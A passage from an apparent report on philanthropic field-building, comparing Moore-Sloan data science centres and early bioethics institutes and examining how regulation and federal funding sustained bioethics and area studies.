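The Sloan Foundation had paid for cognitive science seminars in the 1970s and 1980s. In 2013 it began a much more expensive experiment with the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, this time in data science, the use of computing and statistics to learn from large amounts of data. The foundations approached 15 universities, visited six and chose three: the University of California, Berkeley; New York University (NYU); and the University of Washington. Each received $12.5 million for five years. Muilenburg and Ruttenberg (2019), in *New Collaboration for New Education*, give a slightly higher total of $37.8 million.

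*Evaluation of the Moore-Sloan Data Science Environments* (Katz, 2019), which the foundations commissioned, is the main account of the results. It draws on 132 interviews and on visits up to May 2018. Most of the new posts were not professorships. The centres employed data scientists, typically with doctorates, who did their own research, wrote software and advised researchers across the campus. NYU also hired fellows, whom people there described as assistant professors without the teaching. Universities find these jobs hard to fund. The people who held them liked them, but some worried about how long the jobs would last and saw no route to promotion.

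Professors mostly took part alongside their existing posts, and many drifted away. At Washington, the number involved fell from 33 in 2015 to 24 in 2017. Berkeley listed more professors each year, but one junior fellow guessed that only about 15% of them were regularly in the building. Nearly all blamed a lack of time. NYU did better at its Center for Data Science, where all the faculty held joint appointments and had offices, and a visitor could find them on most days. Katz suggested joint faculty lines as one way for other centres to keep professors involved.

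Tension with departments persisted under joint appointments. Some NYU professors said their chairs thought the centre was taking time away from the department, and two junior professors described how hard it was to serve on its committees while trying for tenure. The centre drew up a new procedure for joint hires and a mentoring programme for joint faculty.

The three universities kept different things after the grant:

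- **Washington** kept its institute. The eScience Institute had opened in 2008 with $1 million a year from the state, and by 2018 its permanent funding had risen to about $1.75 million. Moore-Sloan Data Science Environments put the figure at $2 million, not counting faculty lines. It was still running in January 2026, according to *AI research boost* (2026).
- **Berkeley** created a faculty line in statistics for Fernando Pérez, one of the institute's researchers. UC Investments has since named him as the institute's director. The provost also accepted a plan in 2016 to put roughly two dozen lines into data science across the university. The institute is now part of a new College of Computing, Data Science and Society, according to a UC Berkeley job advertisement.
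- **New York University** turned its centre into a full department within a new school. It announced the change in *Faculty Position and Chair, Center for Data Science, NYU Courant* (2026), an advertisement for someone to lead it. The centre had 23 jointly appointed professors by late 2025, according to New York University, as well as bachelor's, master's and doctoral programmes.

Producing Washington's extra $750,000 to $1 million a year would take an endowment of about $17 million to $22 million, more than the foundations gave the university. The foundations weren't responsible for all of that extra money, because they had picked universities that already seemed committed, and Washington had obtained several half-funded faculty lines before the grant began. NYU also had strong student demand, with nearly 2,000 applicants for about 100 places in its master's programme, and Katz thought the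 programme's fees did much to make the centre financially secure. A field with fewer paying students could use the same joint appointments as NYU and still not get a department.

### Terms worth putting in writing

Nobody has compared joint appointments that had good written agreements with those without them, so the arguments for particular terms are based on how these appointments fail. Naming a tenure home protects the professor, who otherwise risks having two employers with neither taking responsibility for her. The agreement should also specify who pays the whole salary if one side's money runs out.

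The two units can protect the professor's work for the new field by agreeing before the appointment on what kinds of work will count in reviews, who will choose the outside referees, and how much committee work each unit may ask for. Washington includes the institute in annual reviews, which is better than consulting it only at the end because disagreements about standards come up while the professor still has time to respond.

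A joint appointment agreement should include a promise to refill the post in the same field when the holder leaves. Columbia's guidance covers salary, space and income from executive education, but not who chooses the next holder, although an individual agreement could. The promise should also cover Fins's case, in which the professor stays but stops working for the field. A rule requiring both sides to consent to any changes protects a centre only while the centre exists, so the agreement should pass the centre's rights to someone who will outlast it and can enforce the promise, such as the provost. If the provost controls half the salary, a department that wants to hire a Kant scholar instead will have to find that half itself.

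## The first bioethics institutes, inside and outside the university

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, such as when doctors may stop treating a dying patient. The first bioethics institute, the Hastings Center, was founded in 1969. It stayed outside universities and paid its own researchers. The second, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, opened in 1971 as part of Georgetown University, which could offer professorships and degrees. Both still exist. The Kennedy Institute has done better on the four tests, which are about universities, but Hastings gave the early field a journal and a meeting place independent of any one campus.

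### Why Hastings stayed outside

Daniel Callahan, a philosopher with a new Harvard doctorate, had a Ford Foundation grant to write a book about abortion. The encyclopedia article *Bioethics Centers* says the book led him to read law, social science, public policy and medicine, well beyond what philosophers usually read. He worked in the library of the New York Academy of Medicine, where he began to notice articles in medical magazines about new ethical problems. In a recollection published by The Hastings Center, he says these articles gave him the idea for an organisation that would draw on many disciplines and write for the public as well as for doctors.

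Callahan took the idea to Willard Gaylin, a psychoanalyst who taught at Columbia's medical school and lived in the same town, Hastings-on-Hudson, near New York City. They raised money from individuals and foundations, and the centre opened in September 1970. They avoided ties to a university because they feared losing the mix of disciplines. The fear was reasonable, since collaboration between disciplines had already faded at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies.

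The Rockefeller Foundation gave the Hastings Center substantial early funding, according to Open Philanthropy, and philanthropists continued to support it through the 1970s. The centre hired staff researchers, ran workshops, brought in visiting scholars and started the *Hastings Center Report*, which soon became the field's leading journal. It could hire people without a department's approval, but no department was obliged to keep them if the grants ended.

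The centre also trained people for other employers. In 1979 four young scholars spent a year there on fellowships from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency. One of them recalls in *A Tribute to Daniel Callahan 1930-2019* (Bioethics Today, 2019) that two others, Nancy Rhoden and John Arras, went on to distinguished careers in bioethics. The centre was too small to give many such people permanent jobs, so its training was useful to the field only if universities created posts.

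### Chairs and students at Georgetown

André Hellegers was a professor of obstetrics at Georgetown, a Catholic university in Washington, DC. He worried that doctors discussed the ethics of reproductive medicine at conferences but nobody studied it for long. He proposed an institute to the university's president, Robert Henle, and in December 1970 they approached the Joseph P. Kennedy Jr. Foundation, a family foundation concerned mainly with intellectual disability. The institute opened the following July with a grant of $1.35 million, according to The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper.

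The institute established faculty chairs and ran a degree programme with the philosophy department. Its students earned a qualification that other philosophy departments could recognise, which presumably helped them find work. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

Some of the 20 scholars may not have worked on ethics. Georgetown University Library's *The Kennedy Institute of Ethics* says the early institute had three divisions, for bioethics, population research and laboratory work in reproductive biology. The founding grant comes to $67,500 for each of 20 scholars, or a few years' pay at the time, so even inside a university the institute needed other money almost from the start. It found some from government and other private donors, but the library's archive guide, *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Records, 1971-1986, 1996-1997*, still lists "financial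 issues" among the main subjects of the early papers. The library credits Edmund Pellegrino, who directed the institute in the 1980s, with stabilising its finances.

The institute's most useful products were tools that people elsewhere could use. Articles on bioethics were scattered across journals of philosophy, theology, law and medicine, and were hard to search. The institute formally established a library in 1973, compiled a bibliography, and in 1978 created the first electronic database of the literature. Warren Reich edited an encyclopedia that covered more than 300 terms and topics. The government later paid part of the library's costs through an $8 million contract from the National Library of Medicine. *They Came Around...to Giving a Contract to Georgetown's Kennedy Institute*, in Bioethics Today, described the contract as welcome and overdue.

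Two of the institute's scholars, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, wrote the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. It sets out four principles for readers to weigh: respect for a patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Hardly anyone had trained in bioethics, but a doctor or philosopher at another university could teach a course from the book without that training. From 1975 the institute also ran an intensive course each year, at first for health professionals. Like Henry Manne's summer school for law professors, it was for people who already had jobs.

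### The two institutes now

Hastings now calls itself The Hastings Center for Bioethics and is based in Garrison, New York. Its *Charting a Course* (2025) lists 24 staff, six of them research scholars. In 2024 the centre took in $4.53 million for its operations and spent $4.65 million. Private grants and gifts made up 62% of the income, government grants 27% and publications 7%. Its investments were worth $10.8 million, which at a 4.5% payout would provide about $490,000 a year, or about a tenth of its spending. To cover all its spending at that rate, it would need investments of about $103 million.

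The centre therefore has to raise or earn most of its budget every year. The tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Hastings Center Inc* show a deficit in six of the twelve years from 2013 to 2024. The centre had an overall surplus of $3.9 million for the period, but without 2019, when its surplus was $4.9 million, it would have lost about $1 million. The accounts probably exaggerate the swings, because charities often record all of a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it.

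Scholars can still make long careers there. All twelve returns list Erik Parens as a staff scholar, and his pay rose from about $116,000 to $156,000. Federal support has also held up so far. The centre spent $0.94 million of federal money in 2022 (ProcurementExpress, *The Hastings Center, Inc*) and $1.31 million in 2025 (ProcurementExpress, *Audit 403538*, 2026).

The Kennedy Institute of Ethics is part of Georgetown and files no tax return of its own, so outsiders can't easily see its budget or endowment. In early 2026 its website listed a director and seven research scholars, most of whom were also professors of subjects such as philosophy, sociology or neuroscience. It also listed several teaching and clinical faculty and a small staff. That looks like a decline from the 20 scholars of the 1970s, but the early total may have included people in the other two divisions. In the early 1990s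 Pellegrino founded a second bioethics centre at Georgetown, for clinical ethics, and several people now belong to both.

Christine Grady's appointment in 2026 shows how the Kennedy Institute of Ethics shares faculty with the rest of Georgetown. She earned a graduate degree at the university in 1993 and later led the bioethics department at the National Institutes of Health. According to the institute, her primary appointment is in health sciences, where she advises the executive vice president and is a professor of neuroscience in the medical school. She is also affiliated with the philosophy department. The institute gets a prominent scholar without paying for the whole post, but it has a weaker claim to the post when she leaves.

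Endowed chairs give the Kennedy Institute of Ethics a stronger claim to a lasting place in the university. John Keown, who held its Rose F. Kennedy chair in Christian ethics, is now an emeritus professor. In August 2026, when the institute was 55 years old, it announced in its *News & Announcements* that M. Therese Lysaught, who works on theology and medicine, would take the chair and also become a professor in the theology department. So a chair named after the founding funder's family went to another scholar of medical ethics.

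The Hoya reported that a donor later gave $3 million to endow a chair in ethics in honour of her father, Francis J. McNamara Jr., and $600,000 for the institute's Ethics Lab, which designs ethics courses. At a 4.5% payout, $3 million yields $135,000 a year. That is a little over half of an illustrative annual cost of $250,000 for the post, and Georgetown would have to find the rest. The institute's website calls the post a chair "of Philosophy", so unless the terms of the gift are narrower than the title, a future department could argue that a logician qualifies.

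### What independence was worth

The Kennedy Institute comes out ahead on three of the four tests:

| Test | Hastings Center | Kennedy Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-money posts in a university | None; the centre pays its own staff | Endowed chairs, and professors whose departments employ them |
| A degree or required course | None; it offers short programmes, including five days online for undergraduates | A degree programme with the philosophy department |
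| Research money from someone other than the founding funder | Yes, from federal agencies, foundations and individuals | Yes, from government and private donors |
| Universities refill posts in the field | Hastings has no university posts to refill | At least one endowed chair refilled, in 2026 |

Two institutes are too few to prove that the university design is better. The Kennedy Institute had the backing of a rich family, and a Catholic university was probably unusually willing to employ people who studied medicine and theology together. An institute of the same design at a state university might have closed when its first grant ran out.

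The clearest advantage of independence was in hiring. Hastings could employ a lawyer, a theologian or a biologist without having to convince a tenure committee that articles in medical journals counted as philosophy. Its scholars could also change subject freely. The centre's 18 projects in 2024 included work on dementia care, pig organs for human patients, and whether people should ever deliberately drive a species to extinction. A university institute can take on a similar range of questions, but a junior professor there has to consider which ones will impress the home department.

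An independent centre can also bring together scholars from competing universities more easily. Hastings elects fellows, most of whom work elsewhere, and it elected thirteen more in 2024. Joseph Fins of Weill Cornell chairs its board, and Joel Michael Reynolds, a research scholar at the Kennedy Institute, is a fellow. The early field needed a place for bioethics scholars to meet because a university might have only one.

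In a fundraising appeal, The Hastings Center writes that protecting its independence "carries real costs". Management and fundraising took 24% of its spending in 2024. A university provides some of those services to its institutes, usually in return for a share of their grants. Despite its independence, Hastings also relies on universities. Five of its 18 projects in 2024 were subcontracts from universities, and without professors of bioethics it would have few fellows to elect and fewer readers for its journal. Although Hastings helped start the field from outside the university, it could not have given the field a lasting place by itself.

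### Into the medical schools

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy estimates that bioethics received $10 million to $20 million in founding money from private foundations and NEH between the late 1960s and the end of the 1970s. The Kennedy Institute's first grant would have been between 7% and 14% of that. Even if the total is multiplied by six to adjust for inflation, bioethics was very cheap compared with biomedical engineering, partly because bioethicists needed salaries and a library but no laboratories. Muehlhauser thinks the funders "got lucky" because courts and government commissions soon wanted experts in the subject.

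Some of the money went to other universities from the beginning. The Kennedy Foundation funded a medical ethics programme at Harvard's School of Public Health in 1972 and another at the University of Wisconsin's medical school in 1973. The Russell Sage Foundation, which later supported behavioural economics, helped start the less influential Society for Health and Human Values.

At Harvard, the foundation's money also brought in federal money. The Harvard Crimson's *Medical Ethics To Be Taught In an Undergraduate Course* reported in July 1972 that NEH would provide $114,923 to match $57,461 from the Kennedy Foundation, or two federal dollars for each private one. The grants would pay to develop case-based teaching. Whitaker later used matching to commit universities to permanent costs, but this match only added temporary funding, so Harvard could run the course while the money lasted and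 decide later whether to continue it.

Founding funders could also try to steer the work. Anne Davis, a nurse who was a medical ethics fellow in those years, recalls in Nursology's *Anne Davis* that Eunice Kennedy Shriver, the foundation's head, phoned to ask that the fellows concentrate on intellectual disability. Davis was upset at the idea of "dropping everything so that the funding would continue". This is one person's memory of a single episode, but a professor paid by the university would have found it easier to refuse such a request.

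Dozens of bioethics centres opened over the next thirty years, almost all of them in universities. By the 1980s many were in academic medical centres, where a medical school and a hospital work together. The early staff were mostly philosophers and theologians, and lawyers and doctors joined in the 1970s. By 2003 there were more than sixty master's programmes, most of them run jointly by centres and the schools they belonged to. *Bioethics Centers* predicted that future bioethicists would need a degree in the subject and would increasingly work in departments, and suggested that centres might have created a field that no longer needed them.

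Medical schools also shaped what bioethicists studied, as the schools that employed scholars had done in law and economics. Medical schools promote people who publish in medical and scientific journals, whose editors want data. So from the mid-1990s more bioethicists conducted surveys and interviews, and by the early 2000s social scientists and clinicians with research training outnumbered the philosophers at some centres. One recent project, led by the doctor Matthew DeCamp, surveyed patients who had used their health system's chatbot and found that they did not always realise they were talking to a computer. Such findings are useful to a hospital, but producing them is different from arguing about what doctors owe to the dying.

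Nobody seems to have published a count of how many bioethics posts are tenured or on hard money. The Association of Bioethics Program Directors' *Resources* says the association represents the leaders of over 70 academic programmes in North America, but only members can see its 2021 salary survey and collection of appointment policies. The number of programmes is little guide to how secure their posts are. Fins's remark in 2013 that very few people had tenure in bioethics itself is still one of the better clues. Some universities do support their centres. The University of Colorado Center for Bioethics and Humanities' *2025 Annual Report* (2025) calls its university's support "steadfast" in a year that was sometimes hard for the field nationally.

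### Greenwall's faculty scholars

The Greenwall Foundation has supported bioethicists in universities without paying for new posts. Since 2002 it has chosen about three early-career faculty members a year and funded their research in bioethics. The Greenwall Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) counts more than 70 scholars at over 40 institutions. Each award appears to last three years, since the scholars chosen in 2025 are the class of 2028.

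The award can pay for work that a medical or law school might not otherwise reward, at the stage when it matters most for tenure. It also introduces the scholars to one another, which is valuable because a department may have only one or two bioethicists. Past scholars, such as the Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen, now help to run the programme. However, the award moves with the scholar if she leaves, and the university has no obligation to hire another bioethicist.

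Greenwall has kept its capital, unlike Whitaker and Olin. It had $114 million in assets at the end of 2024, and spent $5.6 million on grants and expenses that year, or 4.9% of its assets. Its investment returns more than covered this spending. At that rate, a foundation can choose three scholars a year almost indefinitely, and can help them when other money disappears, as it did during the federal funding cuts of 2025. It could not build thirty departments, but bioethicists have mostly managed with posts in existing schools.

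## Laws and professional rules that made bioethics a requirement

By the early 1990s, American institutions that took federal money for research on people had to have a review board. Hospitals seeking accreditation needed a way to handle ethical problems, and medical schools had to teach ethics. These requirements gave bioethics a security that its founding funders could not have provided. But none of them required institutions to hire a bioethicist. Institutions could often comply by using existing staff, so permanent posts in the field grew much more slowly than the permanent work.

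### From research scandals to review boards

In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published an article describing 22 medical studies that he considered unethical or questionable. According to The Hastings Center's *Bioethics Timeline*, researchers in one of these studies infected disabled children at Willowbrook State School in New York with hepatitis. New machines raised other questions. Ventilators could keep patients breathing even if they would never wake up, and a committee in Seattle had to choose which people with kidney failure would get scarce dialysis treatment.

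In July 1972, the Associated Press revealed that the US Public Health Service had been studying black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, since 1932 and leaving their syphilis untreated. The scandal moved Congress to act. An advisory panel recommended a permanent national board with authority to regulate federally supported research, but the National Research Act of 1974 instead created a commission that would last four years and could only make recommendations. Stevens (2014), in *The History of Bioethics*, adds that a 1968 proposal would have covered health science and society in general, while the new commission dealt only with experiments on people. Leaders of medicine had fought even this narrower commission.

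Congress told the commission to identify the ethical principles that should govern such research. Philosophers and theologians were used to this kind of work, and early staff of the Kennedy Institute helped to write the result, the Belmont Report of 1978. It set out three principles and drew a practical duty from each:

- **Respect for persons** requires researchers to get informed consent.
- **Beneficence** requires them to weigh the risks of a study against its benefits.
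- **Justice** requires them to choose their subjects fairly, instead of relying on people who are poor or confined to institutions.

Universities and hospitals already had some committees that checked research plans and consent forms. The encyclopedia article *Clinical Ethics* explains that the federal government made these review boards compulsory in the 1970s. A university that wanted federal grants for research on people now had to find members for one. Under the federal rules, a board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific. That member can be an ethicist, but can also be a lawyer or a minister. A dean could fill the seat by asking a professor the university already employed, perhaps in exchange for a lighter teaching load.

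### Committees in nearly every hospital

Courts pressed hospitals to set up ethics committees. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that the parents of Karen Quinlan, an unconscious young woman, could have her ventilator removed, and it recommended that hospitals create committees to confirm the prognosis in such cases. In 1983 a second national body, the President's Commission, considered who should decide for patients who could not decide for themselves. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995), it rejected routine review by judges as too cumbersome, adversarial, expensive and public. The commission preferred procedures inside the hospital, and its report included a model bill for setting up ethics committees.

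Committees then spread quickly, though probably less quickly than the most quoted figures suggest. Robert Baker's 2013 history of the subject, which Open Philanthropy quotes, gives the share of hospitals with a committee as 4.3% in 1983 and 60% in 1985. But the 4.3% comes from a survey of more than 400 hospitals with over 200 beds, while the 60% appears to refer to hospitals in general. Another published figure for 1983 is 26%.

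The date of the 60% figure is uncertain too. *Clinical Ethics* gives just over 60% for 1987, while *The Status of Hospital Ethics Committees in Pennsylvania* (1998) attributes 60% to a 1989 survey. *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* (Aulisio, 2016) gives 1% for the early 1980s, over 60% for the late 1980s and over 90% for the late 1990s. The American Medical Association's *Ethics Consultation* (1997) cites surveys that found only 66% to 70%. The safe conclusion is that ethics committees were rare in 1980, common by 1990 and nearly universal by about 2000.

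The Joint Commission, which inspects and accredits American hospitals, introduced its ethics standard after much of this growth, in 1988 according to Baker and in 1992 according to American Medical News (2008). Most hospitals probably had a committee by either date, so the standard cannot have caused most of the increase. It probably led the remaining hospitals to form committees and made it harder for a hospital to disband one that nobody used. The standard required only some way of addressing ethical concerns, so a few doctors, nurses and a chaplain could meet it by gathering once a month.

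The best evidence of what hospitals pay for comes from *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals* (Danis, Fox and colleagues, 2021). The study sampled 600 general hospitals, 462 of which took part, and estimated that 97.1% of hospitals had an ethics programme. It defined a programme broadly, as any official person or group that supplied services such as ethics education or policy advice. The average programme drew on 11 people in the previous year, eight of whom gave it less than an hour a week.

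Hospitals paid for an average of 0.3 of a full-time post in ethics, and 76.3% of them paid for none. Only 5.9% had anyone who worked on ethics full time. Some hospitals gave implausible answers about pay, such as funding two full posts for a few people who each worked less than an hour a week. When Danis and colleagues removed these answers, the field's position looked worse, with the average falling to 0.2 of a post and the share paying for none rising to 83.0%. Only 188 hospitals gave plausible answers to this question, so the exact figures are uncertain.

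Three-tenths of a post is about 12 hours a week. The average programme used about 29 hours of work a week, so hospitals paid specifically for roughly two-fifths of the work, or just over a quarter on the corrected figure. People did the rest as volunteers or as part of other jobs. The comparison is rough because different hospitals answered each question.

Many hospitals have little for an ethicist to do, which helps explain the missing salaries. In a survey covering 1999 and 2000, the median consultation service had handled three cases in a year, and the median was the same when researchers repeated the survey nearly two decades later. Half of the hospitals with fewer than 100 beds told Danis and colleagues that underuse was their biggest problem. Major teaching hospitals averaged one full-time post each, so most of the paid jobs seem to be where academic bioethicists already work.

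That is a problem for universities that train people for the wider market. *Data on Ethics Programs Fill Knowledge Gap* (2021) reports that Danis was surprised by how little money hospitals set aside, and warns that training programmes might struggle to place their graduates in well-funded posts.

### What medical schools had to teach

In 1985 the committee that accredits American medical schools began to require teaching in "ethical, behavioral, and socioeconomic subjects pertinent to medicine". *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics* (Lakhan, Hamlat and colleagues, 2009) quotes a later version of the standard, which says that a school "must teach medical ethics and human values". Both versions let schools choose the topics and methods, but every school had to provide an ethics course, or at least some lectures, and find someone to teach them.

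Baker uses three figures to trace the spread of required bioethics courses. None of the 94 medical schools that replied to a 1972 survey required one, 84% did by 1984, and all 59 schools in a survey published in 2008 did. These surveys counted different things, which becomes clear when their results are compared with figures from the encyclopedia article *Bioethics Education* and from *Ethics Education in U.S. Allopathic Medical Schools* (Jarvis, Meltzer and colleagues, 2023).

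| Year | What the survey counted | Schools |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | A required course in medical ethics | 0 of 94 |
| 1974 | Required teaching in medical ethics | 6 of 107 |
| 1984 or 1985 | Some teaching of "human values" in the first two years | 84% of those replying |
| 1989 | A separate required ethics course | 43 of 127 (34%) |
| 2000 | A separate required ethics course | 46 of 125 (37%) |
| 2008 | Any required coursework in bioethics | 59 of 59 |
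| 2022 | A mandatory introductory course | 54 of 61 (89%) |

The 84% figure is the weakest part of Baker's account. *Bioethics Education* and Lakhan and colleagues both describe it as the share of schools teaching "human values", which might mean a few sessions on how to talk to patients. The figure also dates from the same year as the accreditation standard or the year before, so the standard can hardly have produced it. Medical schools had started to teach the subject on their own, just as hospitals had started to form committees.

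The figures for separate required courses are the most comparable. They rose from almost nothing to about a third of schools by 1989, then barely changed. Even these figures depend on how a survey words its questions. Lakhan and colleagues cite another survey from 2000, in which 79% of the schools that replied said they required a "formal" ethics course, but some of those courses were presumably part of larger ones.

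The figure of 59 out of 59 also covers only about half of the country's medical schools, and those with strong ethics teaching may have been more likely to reply. It is probably still close to the truth. The medical colleges' association found that 124 of its 125 schools covered ethics in a required course in 2003–04, according to Bioethics Today's *Medical Students Say "Where's the Ethics?"*. In another survey, more than a third of students said ethics was missing from their required curriculum. Fewer than 1% of medical students replied to that survey, and a student could also easily forget a subject that took up three afternoons.

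The medical schools in the 2008 survey required an average of 35.6 hours of bioethics over four years, about 1% of all teaching. Fewer than half of the 210 instructors had published anything on the subject since 1990, so many were probably doctors or scientists who taught it alongside their main work. In an earlier survey of deans, however, 70% said their school had at least one full-time ethics teacher. The requirement may therefore support a post or two at many schools, though it is unclear from the deans' answers how many of these teachers had tenure.

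*Bioethics Education* calls the position of ethics teaching in most medical schools "tenuous" and reports that its funding fell even as the subject became an accepted part of the curriculum. *No Method, Thus Madness?*, a short 2006 article in the *Hastings Center Report*, observes that deans become more enthusiastic about their bioethics programmes when they want to show that they are managing research ethics. A small programme is enough for that purpose.

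A stronger mandate may help a field keep its chairs. Germany has required its medical students to study the history, theory and ethics of medicine since 2003. A survey by Schildmann, Bruns and colleagues (2017), *History, Theory and Ethics of Medicine*, received replies from 29 institutes that taught the subject and found at least one professorial chair in 19 faculties. Some of the chairs may have begun as posts in the history of medicine, so the requirement did not necessarily create them. But it lets those faculties cite a teaching need when a chair falls vacant.

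### Why doctors lost the subject

Baker argues that American lawmakers and judges looked beyond doctors for guidance on medical ethics because doctors had not taken charge of the subject. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association (AMA) published ethical principles but let each doctor decide what they meant. When scandals and new machines raised questions that needed authoritative answers, no professional body was used to giving them. Officials turned to philosophers, former theologians, lawyers and others who had been working on the questions. Baker compares this to cola companies filling the gap in the market left by Prohibition's ban on alcohol.

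His main evidence is that other countries had the same problems without the same result. The world's first intensive care unit opened in Copenhagen, the first human heart transplant took place in South Africa, and the British doctor Maurice Pappworth was writing about experiments without consent in 1962, four years before Beecher's article. But doctors' organisations in Britain and the Netherlands kept their authority. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the terms of euthanasia with the legal authorities, and bioethicists played no major part. The British health service quietly restricted dialysis to younger patients, whereas the same shortage in Seattle had led to a committee and an article in *Life* magazine.

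The Dutch case supports Baker's argument well. In 1973 a Dutch court convicted Geertruida Postma, a doctor who had ended her mother's life at her mother's repeated request. It gave her a lenient sentence and acknowledged that doctors need not always prolong pointless suffering. The ruling could have opened the subject to outsiders, as the Quinlan case did in New Jersey, but Dutch doctors had an organisation ready to negotiate.

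Britain fits Baker's theory less neatly, because ethics teaching arrived there too. The Pond Report of 1987 encouraged medical schools to teach ethics but gave no specific guidelines, and little changed at first. *Teaching medical ethics and medical professionalism* recounts that in 1993 the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, recommended including ethics and law in the curriculum. In 1998, teachers of the subject agreed on a core curriculum and urged each school to have at least one full-time ethics instructor. British doctors, who had kept their authority, seem to have delayed the demand for ethics teaching by about a decade and then shaped it themselves. Baker's theory therefore explains who got the authority in the 1970s better than it explains whether a country would eventually want ethics teachers.

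The American medical profession also had some research rules of its own. The American Medical Association (AMA) approved three requirements for research on people in 1946 and endorsed an international code in 1966. The doctors who fought the 1974 commission clearly thought the subject was still theirs, but they had little to bargain with because they had no enforceable rules to offer in place of outside ones. By 1985 they had begun to adapt. The AMA is one of the two sponsors of the committee that made medical schools teach ethics, so organised medicine helped to create the bioethicists' most dependable market.

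A comparison of two countries also can't rule out explanations other than Baker's. American patients were suing their doctors, and judges were writing the law of informed consent in those cases. A country whose courts settle medical disputes may need outside experts no matter how active its medical association is.

### Whether closeness to power narrowed the field

Stevens thinks bioethics gained influence by becoming harmless. Popular critics of science in the 1960s asked who controlled research and whether society should develop some technologies at all. In her account, bioethicists turned these political questions into procedural ones that officials could manage. When Congress asked for principles to guide research on people, it assumed the research would go ahead. The law professor George Annas complained that the commission had never examined the assumptions that research is good, that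 experiments almost never do harm, and that review boards dominated by researchers can protect research subjects.

Other scholars found the same tendency elsewhere. The sociologist John Evans studied the long debate over altering human genes and found that scientists had encouraged moving it from the public to government advisory bodies. He argues that the one option nobody could choose there was to do no genetic engineering of people. The historian David Rothman noticed that committees could debate the treatment of a particular newborn without asking why most babies in intensive care came from poor families.

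Funders also pushed bioethics towards practical guidelines. In 1975 the National Institutes of Health refused to renew a Hastings Center grant on genetics, partly because it saw an "antitechnological" bias in the work and thought the work lacked such guidelines. Hastings came to specialise in guidelines for technologies that it presumed would go ahead. It published guidelines for mass genetic screening but stayed out of a lawsuit against compulsory sickle-cell tests for schoolchildren. Money was only part of the reason, since according to Stevens, Hastings also wanted to avoid splitting its fellows into factions.

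Bioethicists' best reply is that modest advice changed how doctors and scientists treated people once it became law. Albert Jonsen, a bioethicist who criticised an earlier version of Stevens's argument, wrote that the commissions "radically change[d] the practice of scientific research in America". Rothman criticises the field's narrowness but agrees that doctors had a monopoly over medical ethics in 1966 and lost it within a decade. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno openly describes the arrangement as a compromise in which bioethicists watch over science and occasionally restrain it. A review board that makes a researcher rewrite a misleading consent form protects the next volunteer, even if it does not address the purpose of the research.

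Official bioethicists also sometimes gave scientists advice they did not want. In 2001 President George W. Bush appointed the conservative bioethicist Leon Kass to chair a new council, which recommended a four-year moratorium on federal funding for research cloning. Scientists got round the federal restrictions in 2004, when California voters authorised $3 billion for stem cell research, which needed no approval from Washington. Stevens's critics can cite the council's independence, but she can reply that its advice had much less effect once scientists had another source of money.

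Her broader charge, that bioethics gave up the large questions to please doctors and scientists, is harder to test because, as she admits, historians have not yet systematically searched the archives. Teaching provides one small check. In 1985 leading American doctors and ethicists drew up a minimum curriculum that covered consent, refusal of treatment and the care of dying patients. They left out abortion and the fair distribution of medical care because they could not agree on either. The later British curriculum includes the distribution of resources, even though British doctors had kept much more control of the subject. At least in the classroom, disagreement among Americans seems to have narrowed bioethics more than deference to doctors did.

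## What happened when government took over the funding

Congress created work for bioethicists by passing laws that somebody had to carry out. It can also pay for a field's research and training directly, and foundations have often hoped it would. In such a handover, a foundation funds a subject until it has results and graduates to show, then the government accepts that the country needs the subject and takes over the funding, and the foundation moves on. The arrangement is attractive because endowing a field is expensive, while a legislature only has to vote for the money each year.

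Biomedical engineering got a federal institute as government took over its funding. Area studies, the study of world regions across disciplines, had moved to government funding decades earlier, and bioethics research partly did so in the 1990s. Since January 2025, the government has withdrawn money from both area studies and bioethics research.

### From Ford to the Sputnik law

Szanton (2002) reports in *The Politics of Knowledge* that by 1940 American universities had produced no more than 60 doctorates on the non-Western world, most of them about antiquity. This lack of expertise became a problem during the Second World War. In 1944 the Rockefeller Foundation brought together university scholars, officers of the Carnegie Corporation and people who had run the army's wartime language courses. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation then helped start Columbia University's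 Russian Institute in 1946 and had spent more than $8 million on area studies by 1954. Carnegie helped fund similar centres.

The Ford Foundation worked on a much larger scale. Its fellowships gave doctoral students two years of training in a region and its languages, then two years to do research there and write it up. About 2,050 students had received these fellowships by 1972. Ford also gave $120 million to some 15 universities to set up area studies centres. Szanton puts Ford's total spending on the field between 1951 and 1966 at more than $270 million.

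After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, the federal government also began funding language and area teaching, through Title VI of the National Defense Education Act of 1958. By 2002, Title VI supported about 125 centres. It paid part of the cost of their administration, language classes and public events, while universities employed most of the professors.

Congress seemed ready to do far more when it passed the International Education Act in 1966, but it never funded the Act, according to the National Academies' *International Education and Foreign Languages*. A foundation that left because the Act had passed would have been relying on money that never arrived. For 1968, Congress held the existing language and area programmes at $15.7 million, according to the *Washington Liaison Committee Report*. Ford had spent an average of about $17 million a year since 1951.

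In 1972 Ford turned its fellowships over to two national scholarly councils, but continued to supply most of the money for nearly 3,000 more fellowships over the next thirty years. Federal support grew slowly. The New York Times' *Area Studies* reported that the Carter administration asked for $20 million for international education in 1979. Prices had roughly doubled since 1968, so if the two budgets covered the same programmes, the $20 million would have bought considerably less than the earlier $15.7 million.

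Universities therefore had to pay for much of the field themselves. *The role of federal programs in internationalizing the U.S. higher education system* (Ruther, 1994) analysed two federal programmes, including Title VI, and the 506 institutions and consortia that took part in them between 1969 and 1988. It concluded that the federal role was "important but not dominant".

### Where the professors ended up

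The founders of area studies thought it would need its own departments, but by the 1970s most graduate students who specialised in the non-Western world were training in established departments such as history and political science, and then working in them. Area studies departments could offer their graduates fewer jobs, and Szanton writes that colleagues in other departments looked down on them as the product of outside political agendas. Many of these departments shrank. The centres did much better, partly because they did not claim to be departments and so did not threaten anyone.

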